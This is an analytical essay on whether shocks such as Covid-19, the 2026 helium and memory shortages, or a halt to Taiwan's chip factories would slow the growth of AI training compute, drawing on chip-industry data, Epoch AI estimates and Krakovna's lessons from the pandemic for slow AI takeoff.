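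The effects of a freeze might also take time to appear. If developers train on chips that are two and a half years old, as in the 95 runs from the essay on training time, they could keep moving to faster chips for a couple of years after the last improvement. The delay is probably shorter for leading developers, because they buy new chips as soon as they can get them and many of the runs in that sample were small.

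### The slowdown of about 2018

Growth in frontier training compute seems to have slowed once already, without a pandemic, a war or a financial crisis. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year on average from 2010 to May 2024. But a trend with two growth rates fits the data much better, with growth falling to 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 (80% confidence interval: October 2016 to August 2019).

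The size of the slowdown depends a lot on the analysis. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for the board game Go that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth after the slowdown to 3.3-fold a year. If they are left out and the trend can jump suddenly in level as well as change its growth rate, later growth is 4.8-fold a year, not much below the long-run average.

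Early estimates of a slowdown can also be badly wrong. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* identified a separate trend among the largest models, whose training compute had doubled every ten months since about 2015. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, little more than half the later estimate for frontier models.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that AI developers had a "compute overhang" before 2018. Their experiments used much less compute than existing hardware could provide. When they discovered that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute very quickly by using more of the chips already available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. A training run of that size would have taken 1,000 Nvidia P100 chips about two weeks at 40% of their peak speed.

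The history of language models fits this explanation. The largest ones started with much less training compute than the largest AI models of any kind and caught up around mid-2020. From then until May 2024, their training compute grew about fivefold a year. The average from June 2017 to May 2024 was roughly tenfold a year, so growth must have been faster than that before they caught up. Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation, and a fall in developers' willingness to spend could have produced the same pattern. But if the explanation is right, training compute now depends more on new hardware than it did in the mid-2010s, and a chip shortage would affect developers sooner.

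Frontier training compute grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020, then grew more slowly. Had it kept growing at the earlier rate after GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as GPT-4. At the slower rate, compute takes about ten months to grow by that much.

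## What Covid-19 did to computing and AI research

Covid-19 was the first large global shock after developers began training very large AI models. It disrupted the supply of many kinds of chip for about two years, but sales of AI chips grew quickly throughout. If the pandemic delayed the largest training runs at all, the delay was probably a few months. This supports the view that shocks do little to slow AI progress, but Covid-19 was a fairly gentle test because it raised demand for computing, governments spent heavily to support their economies, and AI developers needed very few chips at the time.

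### How the chip shortage began and ended

In early 2020 governments closed factories, first in China and then in many other countries. Carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Anand Joshi, an analyst at the research firm Gigaom, recalled in Datanami's *The Chip Shortage Seems To Be Impacting AI Workloads in the Cloud* (2021) that everyone had expected demand for chips to fall. But people stuck at home bought laptops, tablets and games consoles, and companies moved their work online. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, also gained customers. Tech Newsday's *Cloud Computing Peaks, Chip Shortage Could Create Problems* (2021) puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $50 billion in the third quarter of 2021, about 35% more than a year earlier.

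When car sales recovered, chipmakers had little capacity left. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), their factories ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. Even before the pandemic, manufacturers had difficulty getting the equipment to make older types of chip. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to chip factories in Texas. In March, a fire damaged a Japanese factory that made car chips, and that summer, outbreaks closed packaging plants in Malaysia.

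The U.S. Department of Commerce surveyed more than 150 companies about the chips they found hardest to get. The median buyer had 40 days' stock in 2019 and less than five days' in 2021. With so little stock, a manufacturer might have to send workers home if a single overseas supplier closed for two or three weeks. AIwire (2021) reported in October that chip lead times were the longest since one analyst began tracking them in 2013. Buyers waited 32 weeks for microcontrollers, the small processors that run individual parts of a car. The department estimated that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021, a smaller shortfall than the 11 million Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave.

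Most of the scarce chips were old designs. The department's list includes microcontrollers made with 40- to 250-nanometre processes and analogue chips, which manage power or handle radio signals, made with 40- to 800-nanometre processes. By then, TSMC was making its most advanced processors with a 5-nanometre process. Chipmakers earn little on each old chip, so they had less reason to build new factories for these designs.

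Chipmakers invested heavily overall. The industry's capital spending had never exceeded $115 billion a year before 2021, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, forecast that it would reach almost $150 billion. But new factories take years to build. TSMC set up a Japanese subsidiary in December 2021 to make older types of chip and aimed to start production there by the end of 2024.

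For consumer electronics, the shortage ended mainly because demand fell. Nvidia (2023) reported that its gaming revenue dropped 27% in the year to January 2023, while its inventories roughly doubled to $5.2 billion. The company blamed a post-pandemic downturn, though cryptocurrency miners had also stopped buying its gaming chips. TSMC had planned to spend at least $40 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2022, but spent about $36 billion. Car chips stayed scarce longer. High prices led to new investment, consistent with the insulation argument, but much of the new capacity came too late for the buyers who had needed it.

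### AI chips in the shortage

Nvidia's data-centre business sold most of the world's AI chips. Its revenue grew every year, according to Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) and an earlier company filing.

| Nvidia's financial year | Data-centre revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2020 | $3.0 billion | |
| To January 2021 | $6.7 billion | 124% |
| To January 2022 | $10.6 billion | 58% |
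| To January 2023 | $15.0 billion | 41% |

The 124% rise in data-centre revenue overstates the growth in chip sales, because Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020. Mellanox contributed 10% of Nvidia's total revenue that year, and without it data-centre revenue grew by about 69%. Nvidia also introduced a new AI chip, the A100, in May 2020, after a year in which data-centre revenue had hardly grown. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without a pandemic.

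In February 2021 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company as a whole couldn't meet demand, but that data-centre customers who planned ahead with it shouldn't have a problem. In a filing that month, Nvidia wrote that strong demand had limited supplies of capacity and components, "particularly in Gaming". Samsung made most of Nvidia's new gaming chips, while TSMC made the A100, a data-centre chip.

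TSMC shipped 14.2 million wafers in 2021, up from 12.4 million in 2020, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*. Its revenue rose 25% in dollars. Processes of 7 nanometres and below, including the one used to make the A100, brought in 50% of its wafer revenue, up from 41%. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, sales from these processes rose by about half, while sales from older ones rose by 6%. Swarajya reports that TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and ordinary computer processors, grew 34%. Revenue from smartphone chips grew 8%.

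Sales grew, but some customers may still not have got all the chips they wanted. Joshi had heard from users who had to queue for cloud graphics processors (GPUs), some of which had previously sat idle. He suspected that cloud providers hadn't been able to add as many as they wanted, but he had no first-hand knowledge of their plans. He also said that roughly 100 start-ups were designing AI chips, and that chip factories had told some of them to wait.

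Shortages of older chips could also hold up servers with the latest AI processors, which still need cheap parts to manage their power. The Department of Commerce found those parts scarce. TechRadar's *Server chip shortage could drag on through the rest of 2021* (2021) cited anonymous industry sources who said that some critical server chips took 52 to 70 weeks to arrive. Nvidia's annual report mentions past lead times of more than 12 months, along with premiums and deposits to secure supplies, but doesn't identify the products.

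A better-documented shortage of AI chips came in 2023, after the pandemic shortage had eased. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can't keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) reported in April that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting customers' access to GPUs. The main cause was a rush to build AI products after the release of ChatGPT. The growth of AI seems to have strained the supply of AI chips more than Covid-19 did.

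### Whether training compute slowed

If Covid-19 held back the largest training runs, growth in their compute should have slowed after early 2020. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several hundred models, and the growth rates below come from the largest of these. GNMT was Google's translation system, AlphaStar was DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, and the others are language models.

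| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 (6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP) | AlphaStar, October 2019 (1.1 × 10²³) | 2.5× |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 (1.1 × 10²³) | PaLM, April 2022 (2.5 × 10²⁴) | 3.6× |
| Meena, January 2020 (1.1 × 10²³) | PaLM, April 2022 (2.5 × 10²⁴) | 4.2× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (3.1 × 10²³) | PaLM, April 2022 (2.5 × 10²⁴) | 3.1× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (3.1 × 10²³) | GPT-4, March 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 4.5× |

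The growth rate depends heavily on which models are compared. Measuring from GPT-3 to PaLM gives the slowest growth of the pandemic years, 3.1-fold, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its date. Starting from Meena, only four months earlier, raises the rate to 4.2-fold. All the pandemic-era rates are higher than the pre-pandemic rate from GNMT to AlphaStar. Epoch AI separately estimates that frontier growth slowed before Covid-19, with a range of dates ending in August 2019.

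The strongest sign of a slowdown is a gap after GPT-3. For over 14 months, no model in Epoch AI's data used much more than a quarter of GPT-3's compute. But a longer gap occurred before the pandemic, when no model exceeded GNMT's compute for 19 months. The gap after GPT-3 also ended while chips were scarce, which suggests that the shortage hadn't been holding developers back. Seven models that used more compute than GPT-3 came out between August and December 2021, when lead times for chips were near their peak. Their developers included AI21 Labs in Israel and Baidu in China, so access to enough chips wasn't limited to one rich company.

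These figures don't rule out a delay of about half a year. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3, the largest model would have reached PaLM's level six to seven months before PaLM came out. GPT-4 was only about two months behind the same path. At 4.2-fold growth, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier models since about 2018, PaLM was five months late and GPT-4 nearly two months early. This pattern fits the weak version of the insulation claim, in which the industry makes up a short delay. It could also be random variation, since one company's choice of release date can move these results by months. Both growth rates are also based partly on models trained during the pandemic, so neither is a clean estimate of how fast compute would have grown without it.

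A more serious weakness of this test is that the largest training runs needed so few chips that even a severe shortage might not have affected them. A thousand A100s running at 40% of their peak speed could have trained GPT-3 in about a month. At roughly $15,000 each, they would have cost $15 million, or about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2021. If Nvidia had made only half as many chips, OpenAI could probably still have bought a thousand. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own TPU chips, also a small number for a company of its size.

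The leading developers now need too many chips to assume that a shortage won't affect them. xAI, for example, needed hundreds of thousands for Colossus. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter to January 2026, about 64 times as much as in the last quarter before the pandemic.

### Investment, research and supercomputers

Private investment in AI companies grew 9.3% in 2020, a faster rate than in 2019, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2021. It roughly doubled in 2021, then fell by about 27% in 2022. Very low interest rates probably explain much of the boom, and the fall came as central banks raised them. The pandemic also directed some money towards AI. Companies using AI to discover drugs raised more than $13.8 billion in 2020, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019.

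Chip companies could also still raise money. Nvidia borrowed $5 billion on 31 March 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown. Eight days earlier, the US central bank had announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and the US government went on to approve more than $4 trillion of relief spending. It is hard to know how investors would have treated AI without this support.

The number of AI papers also kept rising in 2020. By Stanford's count, AI journal publications grew 34.5% that year, compared with 19.6% in 2019. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to about 9,450 in 2020, then slipped to about 9,100 in 2021. But paper counts are a poor measure of progress. Many of the 2020 papers described work started before the pandemic, and people who couldn't travel may have had more time to write up old results.

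Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 American and European scientists and found that their average working week fell from 61 hours to 54 in the first months of the pandemic. Scientists with young children and those who needed laboratories lost the most research time, while computer scientists and mathematicians lost relatively little. Some of the same researchers later found that scientists who hadn't switched to studying Covid-19 started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. If AI researchers also started fewer projects, the effect on published work would have appeared a year or two later. The dip in NeurIPS submissions fits this, but it is small, and submissions reached a new high in 2022.

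Supercomputers show a clearer slowdown, although it is hard to attribute to Covid-19. The TOP500 project ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. Its November 2020 list had the fewest new entries since the project began in 1993, and the combined speed of the 500 machines had grown only 9% in six months. Closed borders and delayed deliveries could have caused this, since technicians have to assemble a supercomputer on site. But combined speed had grown even less, about 6%, in the second half of 2019, before the pandemic. Japan's Fugaku took first place in June 2020, after its operators had started using part of it ahead of schedule for Covid-19 research.

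The list is also a weak guide to AI computing. It ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers rarely need, and many companies don't submit their systems.

### What a deadlier pandemic would change

The 1918 influenza killed a far larger share of humanity than Covid-19, and many of the dead were young adults, whereas Covid-19 mostly killed older people. A disease like the 1918 influenza would therefore threaten far more of the people who make chips, build data centres and design models than Covid-19 did.

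Chip factories would probably be the greatest worry, but Covid-19 hardly tested the most important ones. Taiwan recorded fewer than 1,000 cases in 2020, and its first large outbreak came in May 2021. TSMC kept its factories running through both years, but Taiwan had very little infection for most of that time. An outbreak at another Taiwanese company, King Yuan Electronics, shows what could have happened. The company, which tests chips, stopped work for two days in June 2021 after the virus spread among its workers, and expected to lose about a third of that month's output.

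Chip factories have some protection against a pandemic because they are highly automated, and workers in the cleanest areas already wear full suits and breathe filtered air. But workers share canteens and dormitories, and many might stay at home if the disease were likely to kill them. Money can help, as when TSMC bought five million vaccine doses for Taiwan during the 2021 outbreak, but that was possible only because scientists had developed a vaccine within a year.

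A longer border closure would slow new factories more than existing ones. Chipmakers depend on engineers from foreign equipment companies to install and repair machines, and these engineers can do only part of the work by video link. If they couldn't travel for a year, factories could keep making chips with the machines they had, but capacity would grow more slowly.

Data centres are more exposed to a pandemic than they were in 2020, because AI developers now need enormous new ones. Construction crews can't work from home. If all building stopped for six months, capacity due to open during the halt or soon after would arrive at least six months late, even if chip factories stayed open. The chips made in the meantime would pile up in warehouses. Developers could use them to make up some of the lost time once building resumed, if they had enough power and workers.

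Research would probably suffer less. A fall in working time from 61 hours a week to 54 is a loss of about 11%. If AI research slowed by that much for a year, it would lose about six weeks of progress. If it slowed by a third because many researchers were ill, bereaved or caring for relatives, it would lose four months. Losing particular people could matter more, since a few researchers have rare knowledge about how to train the largest models. But AI systems, which illness doesn't affect, now do some of the research.

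Demand is the hardest part to predict. People would again work and shop from home where they could, and governments might use AI in the search for treatments. But Covid-19 raised spending on electronics partly because most people in rich countries kept their incomes. A disease that killed tens of millions of working people could reduce spending on nearly everything. Governments might also direct electricity, transport and cloud computing to hospitals and food suppliers.

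Closures on the scale of 1918 might delay the growth of compute by a few months to a little over a year. A much longer delay would probably require a lasting depression or damage to chip factories. This range is a rough judgement, since nobody has observed a modern chip industry in a pandemic on that scale.

### The lessons for AI that Krakovna drew in 2020

How long factories stayed closed would depend a lot on how well governments prepared. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed governments' handling of Covid-19 and asked whether society would manage the danger from advanced AI well if AI transformed the economy gradually. Her subject was this danger rather than delays to AI. She used AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles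 over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

A slow takeoff should give institutions time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had the same advantages in the pandemic and that most wasted them. Governments had experience of earlier epidemics such as SARS, but Covid-19 could spread through people without symptoms, so the old lessons didn't fully apply. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

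Covid-19 is only a loose analogy for a slow AI takeoff, which would give governments years to respond rather than weeks. AI developers can also choose not to release a dangerous system, whereas Covid-19 was not a product that anyone chose to release. However, Covid-19 became a visible emergency that eventually forced governments to act, and gradual changes in AI might never produce such an emergency.

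In a later comment, Krakovna added examples of governments repeating mistakes. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to cancel Christmas, and several countries banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice, at least against threats like those they have already faced.

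## Whether a cut in chip supplies would stop the growth of compute

Covid-19 disrupted chip supplies at a time when AI developers needed few chips. The shortages of 2026 were a harder test, because by then AI companies were among the chip industry's biggest customers. A war cut off about 30% of the world's helium, which chipmaking requires, but chipmakers found enough elsewhere and production of AI chips kept rising. AI demand also outgrew the supply of memory. That shortage limits how many AI chips companies can build, but the number is still growing quickly. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would be much worse than either shortage, and could set compute back by two years or more.

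### How chipmakers coped without Qatar's helium

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest helium production complex, according to *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026). The state company QatarEnergy shut its plants there and said full repairs would take three to five years. Iran also stopped ships from leaving the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, stranding helium that Qatar had already produced.

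Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and lithography machines, and to carry other gases into the chambers where they deposit thin films on a chip. The physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon, another unreactive gas, might cost 10,000 times as much. Most helium is a by-product of liquefied natural gas, so producers can't easily make more when its price rises. Helium is also hard to store, because the liquid slowly warms and boils, and after 40 to 60 days its containers have to vent gas to relieve the pressure.

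Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, a category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar.

Many people expected the helium shortage to cause serious trouble. DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned in March that a long shortage could reduce the supply of advanced chips and force some companies to scale back their data centres. Moody's, a credit rating agency, raised similar concerns in April. In June, Kara reported that East Asian chip factories had almost used up their 60-to-90-day emergency stocks. She thought that shortages at memory factories would probably lead to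 a shortage of finished AI chips within a year. Zafar (2026) reported that Intel's chief executive also warned that month that helium could hold back AI chips.

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, written for the research firm TechInsights, predicted the opposite on 31 March. He called the helium shortage "most likely a nothing burger" for chip sales. He had examined sales after nine earlier disasters, one of which knocked out half the world's capacity for a packaging material. On average, sales in the year after a disaster were slightly above their five-year moving average. Hutcheson credited the industry's supply managers, who he thought were much better than the carmakers' managers who were caught unprepared in 2021.

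This evidence is useful but has weaknesses. The moving average includes months after each disaster, so a long slump would lower the average too and look smaller than it was. There are also only nine cases, and dollar sales can stay steady when output falls if prices rise enough.

Chipmakers first relied on their stocks. In April TSMC said that it had safety stocks and several suppliers in different regions, and expected no near-term effect on its operations, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Chipmakers then bought from other countries. Wang (2026) found from customs data that by mid-July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their noble gases, including helium, from the United States than from any other country. Recycling probably helped less, since it is still uncommon and chipmakers had already cut their use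 of helium after earlier shortages.

Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026). On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao thought the ban could tighten the market further (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). But it probably removed much less supply than the attack on Qatar did, because China still imports much of its own helium (Li, August 2026).

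Chipmakers could replace Qatar's helium partly because they use only about 24% of the world's supply, by Kara's figures. After the loss of Qatar's 30%, the remaining 70% was still nearly three times what chipmakers had been using (0.70 ÷ 0.24 = 2.9). They could outbid some other buyers, such as makers of party balloons, for the share they needed. The rest of the supply wasn't all open to them, since hospitals need helium for scanners, long-term contracts tie up much of the supply, and chip factories need very pure gas.

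Some buyers did run short of helium. Gas suppliers gave priority to makers of advanced processors and to healthcare, and sent much less to makers of high-capacity hard drives, which contain helium. Prices of those drives rose 20% to 50%. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers had started rationing. In November about 30% of the world's helium supply was still unavailable, but the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant.

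The war also threatened energy supplies. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on fuel shipped through it. Both had stockpiles, and the energy shock doesn't seem to have interrupted chip production much, if at all.

A rise in electricity prices also matters less to AI developers than a rise in chip prices. A chip like those in xAI's Colossus system costs about $35,000 with its surrounding hardware and draws about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about $1,050 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the hardware lasts four years, doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of hardware and power by about a tenth.

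### What chipmakers reported after the shock

TSMC's results are the best evidence that helium didn't limit production of AI processors. The company publishes a revenue forecast each quarter, and it made its second-quarter forecast in April, while the strait was closed.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's revenue forecast | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $39.0–40.2 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Third | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.7 billion |
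| Fourth | $52.3–54.3 billion | |

TSMC now expects revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026 (Chen, 2026). Wafer shipments increased in the third quarter, so the growth didn't come only from higher prices. These figures come from TSMC's own announcements and from the partial transcript of its October earnings call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

Nobody mentioned helium in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July. TSMC had warned in April that more expensive gases and chemicals might reduce its profits. Instead, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 66.2% to 67.7% in the second quarter. It fell to 66.4% in the third, and the company blamed the fall mainly on the cost of starting up its 2-nanometre process.

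Helium is probably too small a cost for a 30% price rise to matter. TSMC's production costs in the second quarter were about $13 billion. Even if helium made up 1% of them, a 30% rise in its price would have cost the company about $39 million, or 0.1% of its revenue.

Early in the war, SK hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the helium shortage would affect it. Ansari and Kyal (2026), in *SK Hynix postQ*, reported that its second-quarter profits were well above analysts' forecasts, but that its revenue was slightly below them because of weaker sales of DRAM, the main type of working memory. Helium could conceivably have contributed to the weaker DRAM sales, but Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion), above forecasts of 98.2 trillion.

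Samsung had expected the helium shortage to have a minimal short-term effect, according to gmt8press. Bernstein later forecast that Samsung would overtake SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, which would be surprising if Samsung were short of helium. Nvidia doesn't make its own chips, so a helium shortage would affect it mainly through TSMC and the memory makers. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes Nvidia's processors, rose 20% in the second quarter and 22% in the third. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips also rose sharply in the third quarter.

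Hutcheson has therefore been right about sales so far. The pessimists were right that chipmakers couldn't do without helium and had bought too much of it from one country, but they underestimated how quickly chipmakers could find other sellers. Kara's forecast of an AI chip shortage runs until mid-2027, so it could still come true. AI chips are already scarce, but their makers blame high demand and the time it takes to build factories.

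The industry was also somewhat lucky. The helium market had been in surplus in 2025, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, and the largest producer that year, the United States, was far from the war. If the same attack had come during a shortage, chipmakers might have had to cut production before they found new supplies.

### The memory shortage

The memory shortage began because AI companies wanted more memory than manufacturers could make. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI alone reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of global output.

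A gigabyte of HBM for AI chips takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary computer memory. Each extra gigabyte of HBM that a factory makes by switching wafers therefore means about three fewer gigabytes of memory for computers, phones and cars.

Companies outside AI have therefore suffered most. In June 2026, American trade groups for carmakers, telecoms companies, medical device makers and retailers asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage. TSMC said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer electronics. Carmakers also went without chips during the Covid-era shortage while AI developers mostly got theirs, but AI demand is the main cause of the current shortage.

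Prices have risen a lot, though estimates differ widely. The investment company BlackRock, quoted by Axios in the spring, said that prices for chip components had risen 17-fold in a year. SK hynix's accounts suggest that its own prices rose less. Its third-quarter revenue was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, while its costs (revenue minus operating profit) were only 1.6 times as high. If its output didn't fall and rose no faster than its costs, its average price was between 2.6 and 4.3 times as high. Its operating margin reached 80%.

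Memory has also become a larger part of the cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each component in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and multiplied it by the number of chips produced.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Processor | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

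Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of spending is much more likely to have risen than fallen between early 2024 and late 2025, partly because newer chips carry more memory. Each of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 3.6 times as much as an H100. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the share could have fallen from 62% to 54%, if memory cost as much as it plausibly could in early 2024 and as little as it plausibly could in late 2025, with the other costs at the opposite extremes.

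Higher prices alone probably wouldn't stop AI companies from buying memory. Epoch AI's figures imply that they spent roughly $32 billion on high-bandwidth memory in 2025. If the price had doubled, the same memory would have cost another $32 billion, or about 5% of the $650 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were expected to spend on data centres in 2026.

The shortage raises prices and also limits how many chips companies can build. SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Existing contracts and orders under negotiation would take up effectively all of its DRAM and HBM production until 2029. To build more AI chips, some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight, which makes 50% more stacks from the same number of layers.

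This works well if developers mainly need more arithmetic, as they do in the first phase of training. It works less well for AI agents, since memory often limits how many of them a chip can run. SK hynix expects that larger memory dies in the next generation of HBM will make up for much of the loss.

TSMC's capacity, as well as memory, limits how many AI chips companies can build. TSMC had expanded advanced packaging after the shortage of early 2025, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also described a very large gap between supply and demand for the most advanced processors. More memory might therefore let companies build only slightly more AI chips until TSMC expanded its capacity too.

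Even so, the shortage may not have delayed compute by much. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If AI companies could really use twice as many chips as they can get, supply would be about nine months behind demand. The true delay is probably shorter, because buyers tend to exaggerate their needs during a shortage. Wei said that he believed each customer's forecast, but not all of them together.

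Compute growth may have slowed. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, and in November that it had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, so the difference is only weak evidence of a slowdown. But if the memory shortage did cause one, it could last for years. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, even though it plans to invest much more in 2027.

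### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered war the shock most likely to derail AI, and their main concern was Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. Semafor puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90%. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make sub-10-nanometre processors. Taiwan's share has probably fallen slightly since TSMC began production in Arizona.

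TSMC's first Arizona factory already makes some AI processors. The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and a factory in Japan should follow in 2028. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors outside Taiwan. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona in total. But according to 张, it also plans 13 new factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Taiwan will therefore remain the centre of production for a long time.

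Surviving factories could not quickly take over all of Taiwan's work. A chip designer can't send a TSMC design straight to Samsung or Intel, because each manufacturer's process has its own design rules. Engineers have to adapt the design, make test chips and find out why some fail. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that changing manufacturer takes about five years. Wei has a reason to exaggerate, and a designer in an emergency might accept a worse chip sooner, but the work would still take years.

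Packaging would be another problem, because TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. A processor made in Arizona isn't a finished AI chip until it is packaged with its memory. TSMC's customers have started to consider EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, and Arizona will get its own packaging factories, but neither would be likely to replace Taiwan's capacity in a war next year.

Money wouldn't quickly make up for a cut in chip supplies, because a new factory can't produce chips until builders have finished it and ASML has delivered the lithography machines. In the present shortage, TSMC had $126 billion in cash and securities in September 2026 and its customers wanted to buy more chips, but the factories it is building won't open until 2027 and 2028. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's capacity would take at least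 three years and $350 billion, though the cost would probably be much higher now.

Other published estimates of the damage cover the whole economy. The same 2021 report estimated that a one-year halt to chip production in Taiwan would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output, and the cost of a blockade at about 5%. These figures are rough and don't measure how much compute would be lost, but they suggest that AI companies would have to rebuild their chip supply during a severe recession.

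Chips already in data centres would keep working. Most of them are in the United States, far from any fighting in Taiwan. Some chips would fail each year and replacements would be scarce, but owners would have no reason to retire old chips early. Developers could train larger models for a while by using chips that normally run models for customers.

So the world would keep most of its existing compute, but the total would grow more slowly. The table shows how far computing capacity would fall behind its prewar trend if it had been growing 2.6-fold a year. It assumes that surviving production stays constant and that no installed chips fail.

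| AI chip production that continues | Delay after one year | Delay after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 36 months |
| 10% | 11 months | 33 months |
| 30% | 9 months | 28 months |
| 100%, but with no further growth | 4 months | 19 months |

The last row is more plausible for a war than it may look, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for much of the surviving capacity. AI chips took up only a small share of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. They take up more now and would also need packaging, so AI companies probably couldn't maintain their full supply. Even if they did, after three years compute would be more than a year and a half behind its normal growth, which depends on producing far more chips each year than the year before.

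The industry would struggle to make up a loss this large. If only 10% of production continued for three years, returning compute to its old path within another three would require the world's computing capacity to grow more than sixfold a year, compared with 2.6-fold a year before the war. Growth might have slowed even without the war, which would make catching up easier. Otherwise, much of the delay would probably last for years.

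A short blockade would be less damaging. If TSMC's factories survived, they could restart once fuel and materials could reach Taiwan again, although engineers might need months to restore normal output. South Korean memory makers could keep producing HBM in the meantime and store it. When the blockade ended, AI companies could use that memory and outbid other customers for extra processor wafers. With enough packaging capacity, they might make up most of a delay of a few months.

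### When substitution works

The argument that money overcomes shortages is strongest when AI companies use only a small share of an input, because they can then gain more by outbidding other buyers.

| Input | Share already in use | Largest possible supply, compared with current use |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, for all chipmakers | 24% before the war | 2.9× after losing 30% of world supply |
| Advanced processor wafers, for the four largest American AI chip designers | 11% in 2024–25 | 9× |
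| All memory, for data centres | 70% in 2026 | 1.4× |
| HBM, for AI chip designers | nearly all | about 1× |

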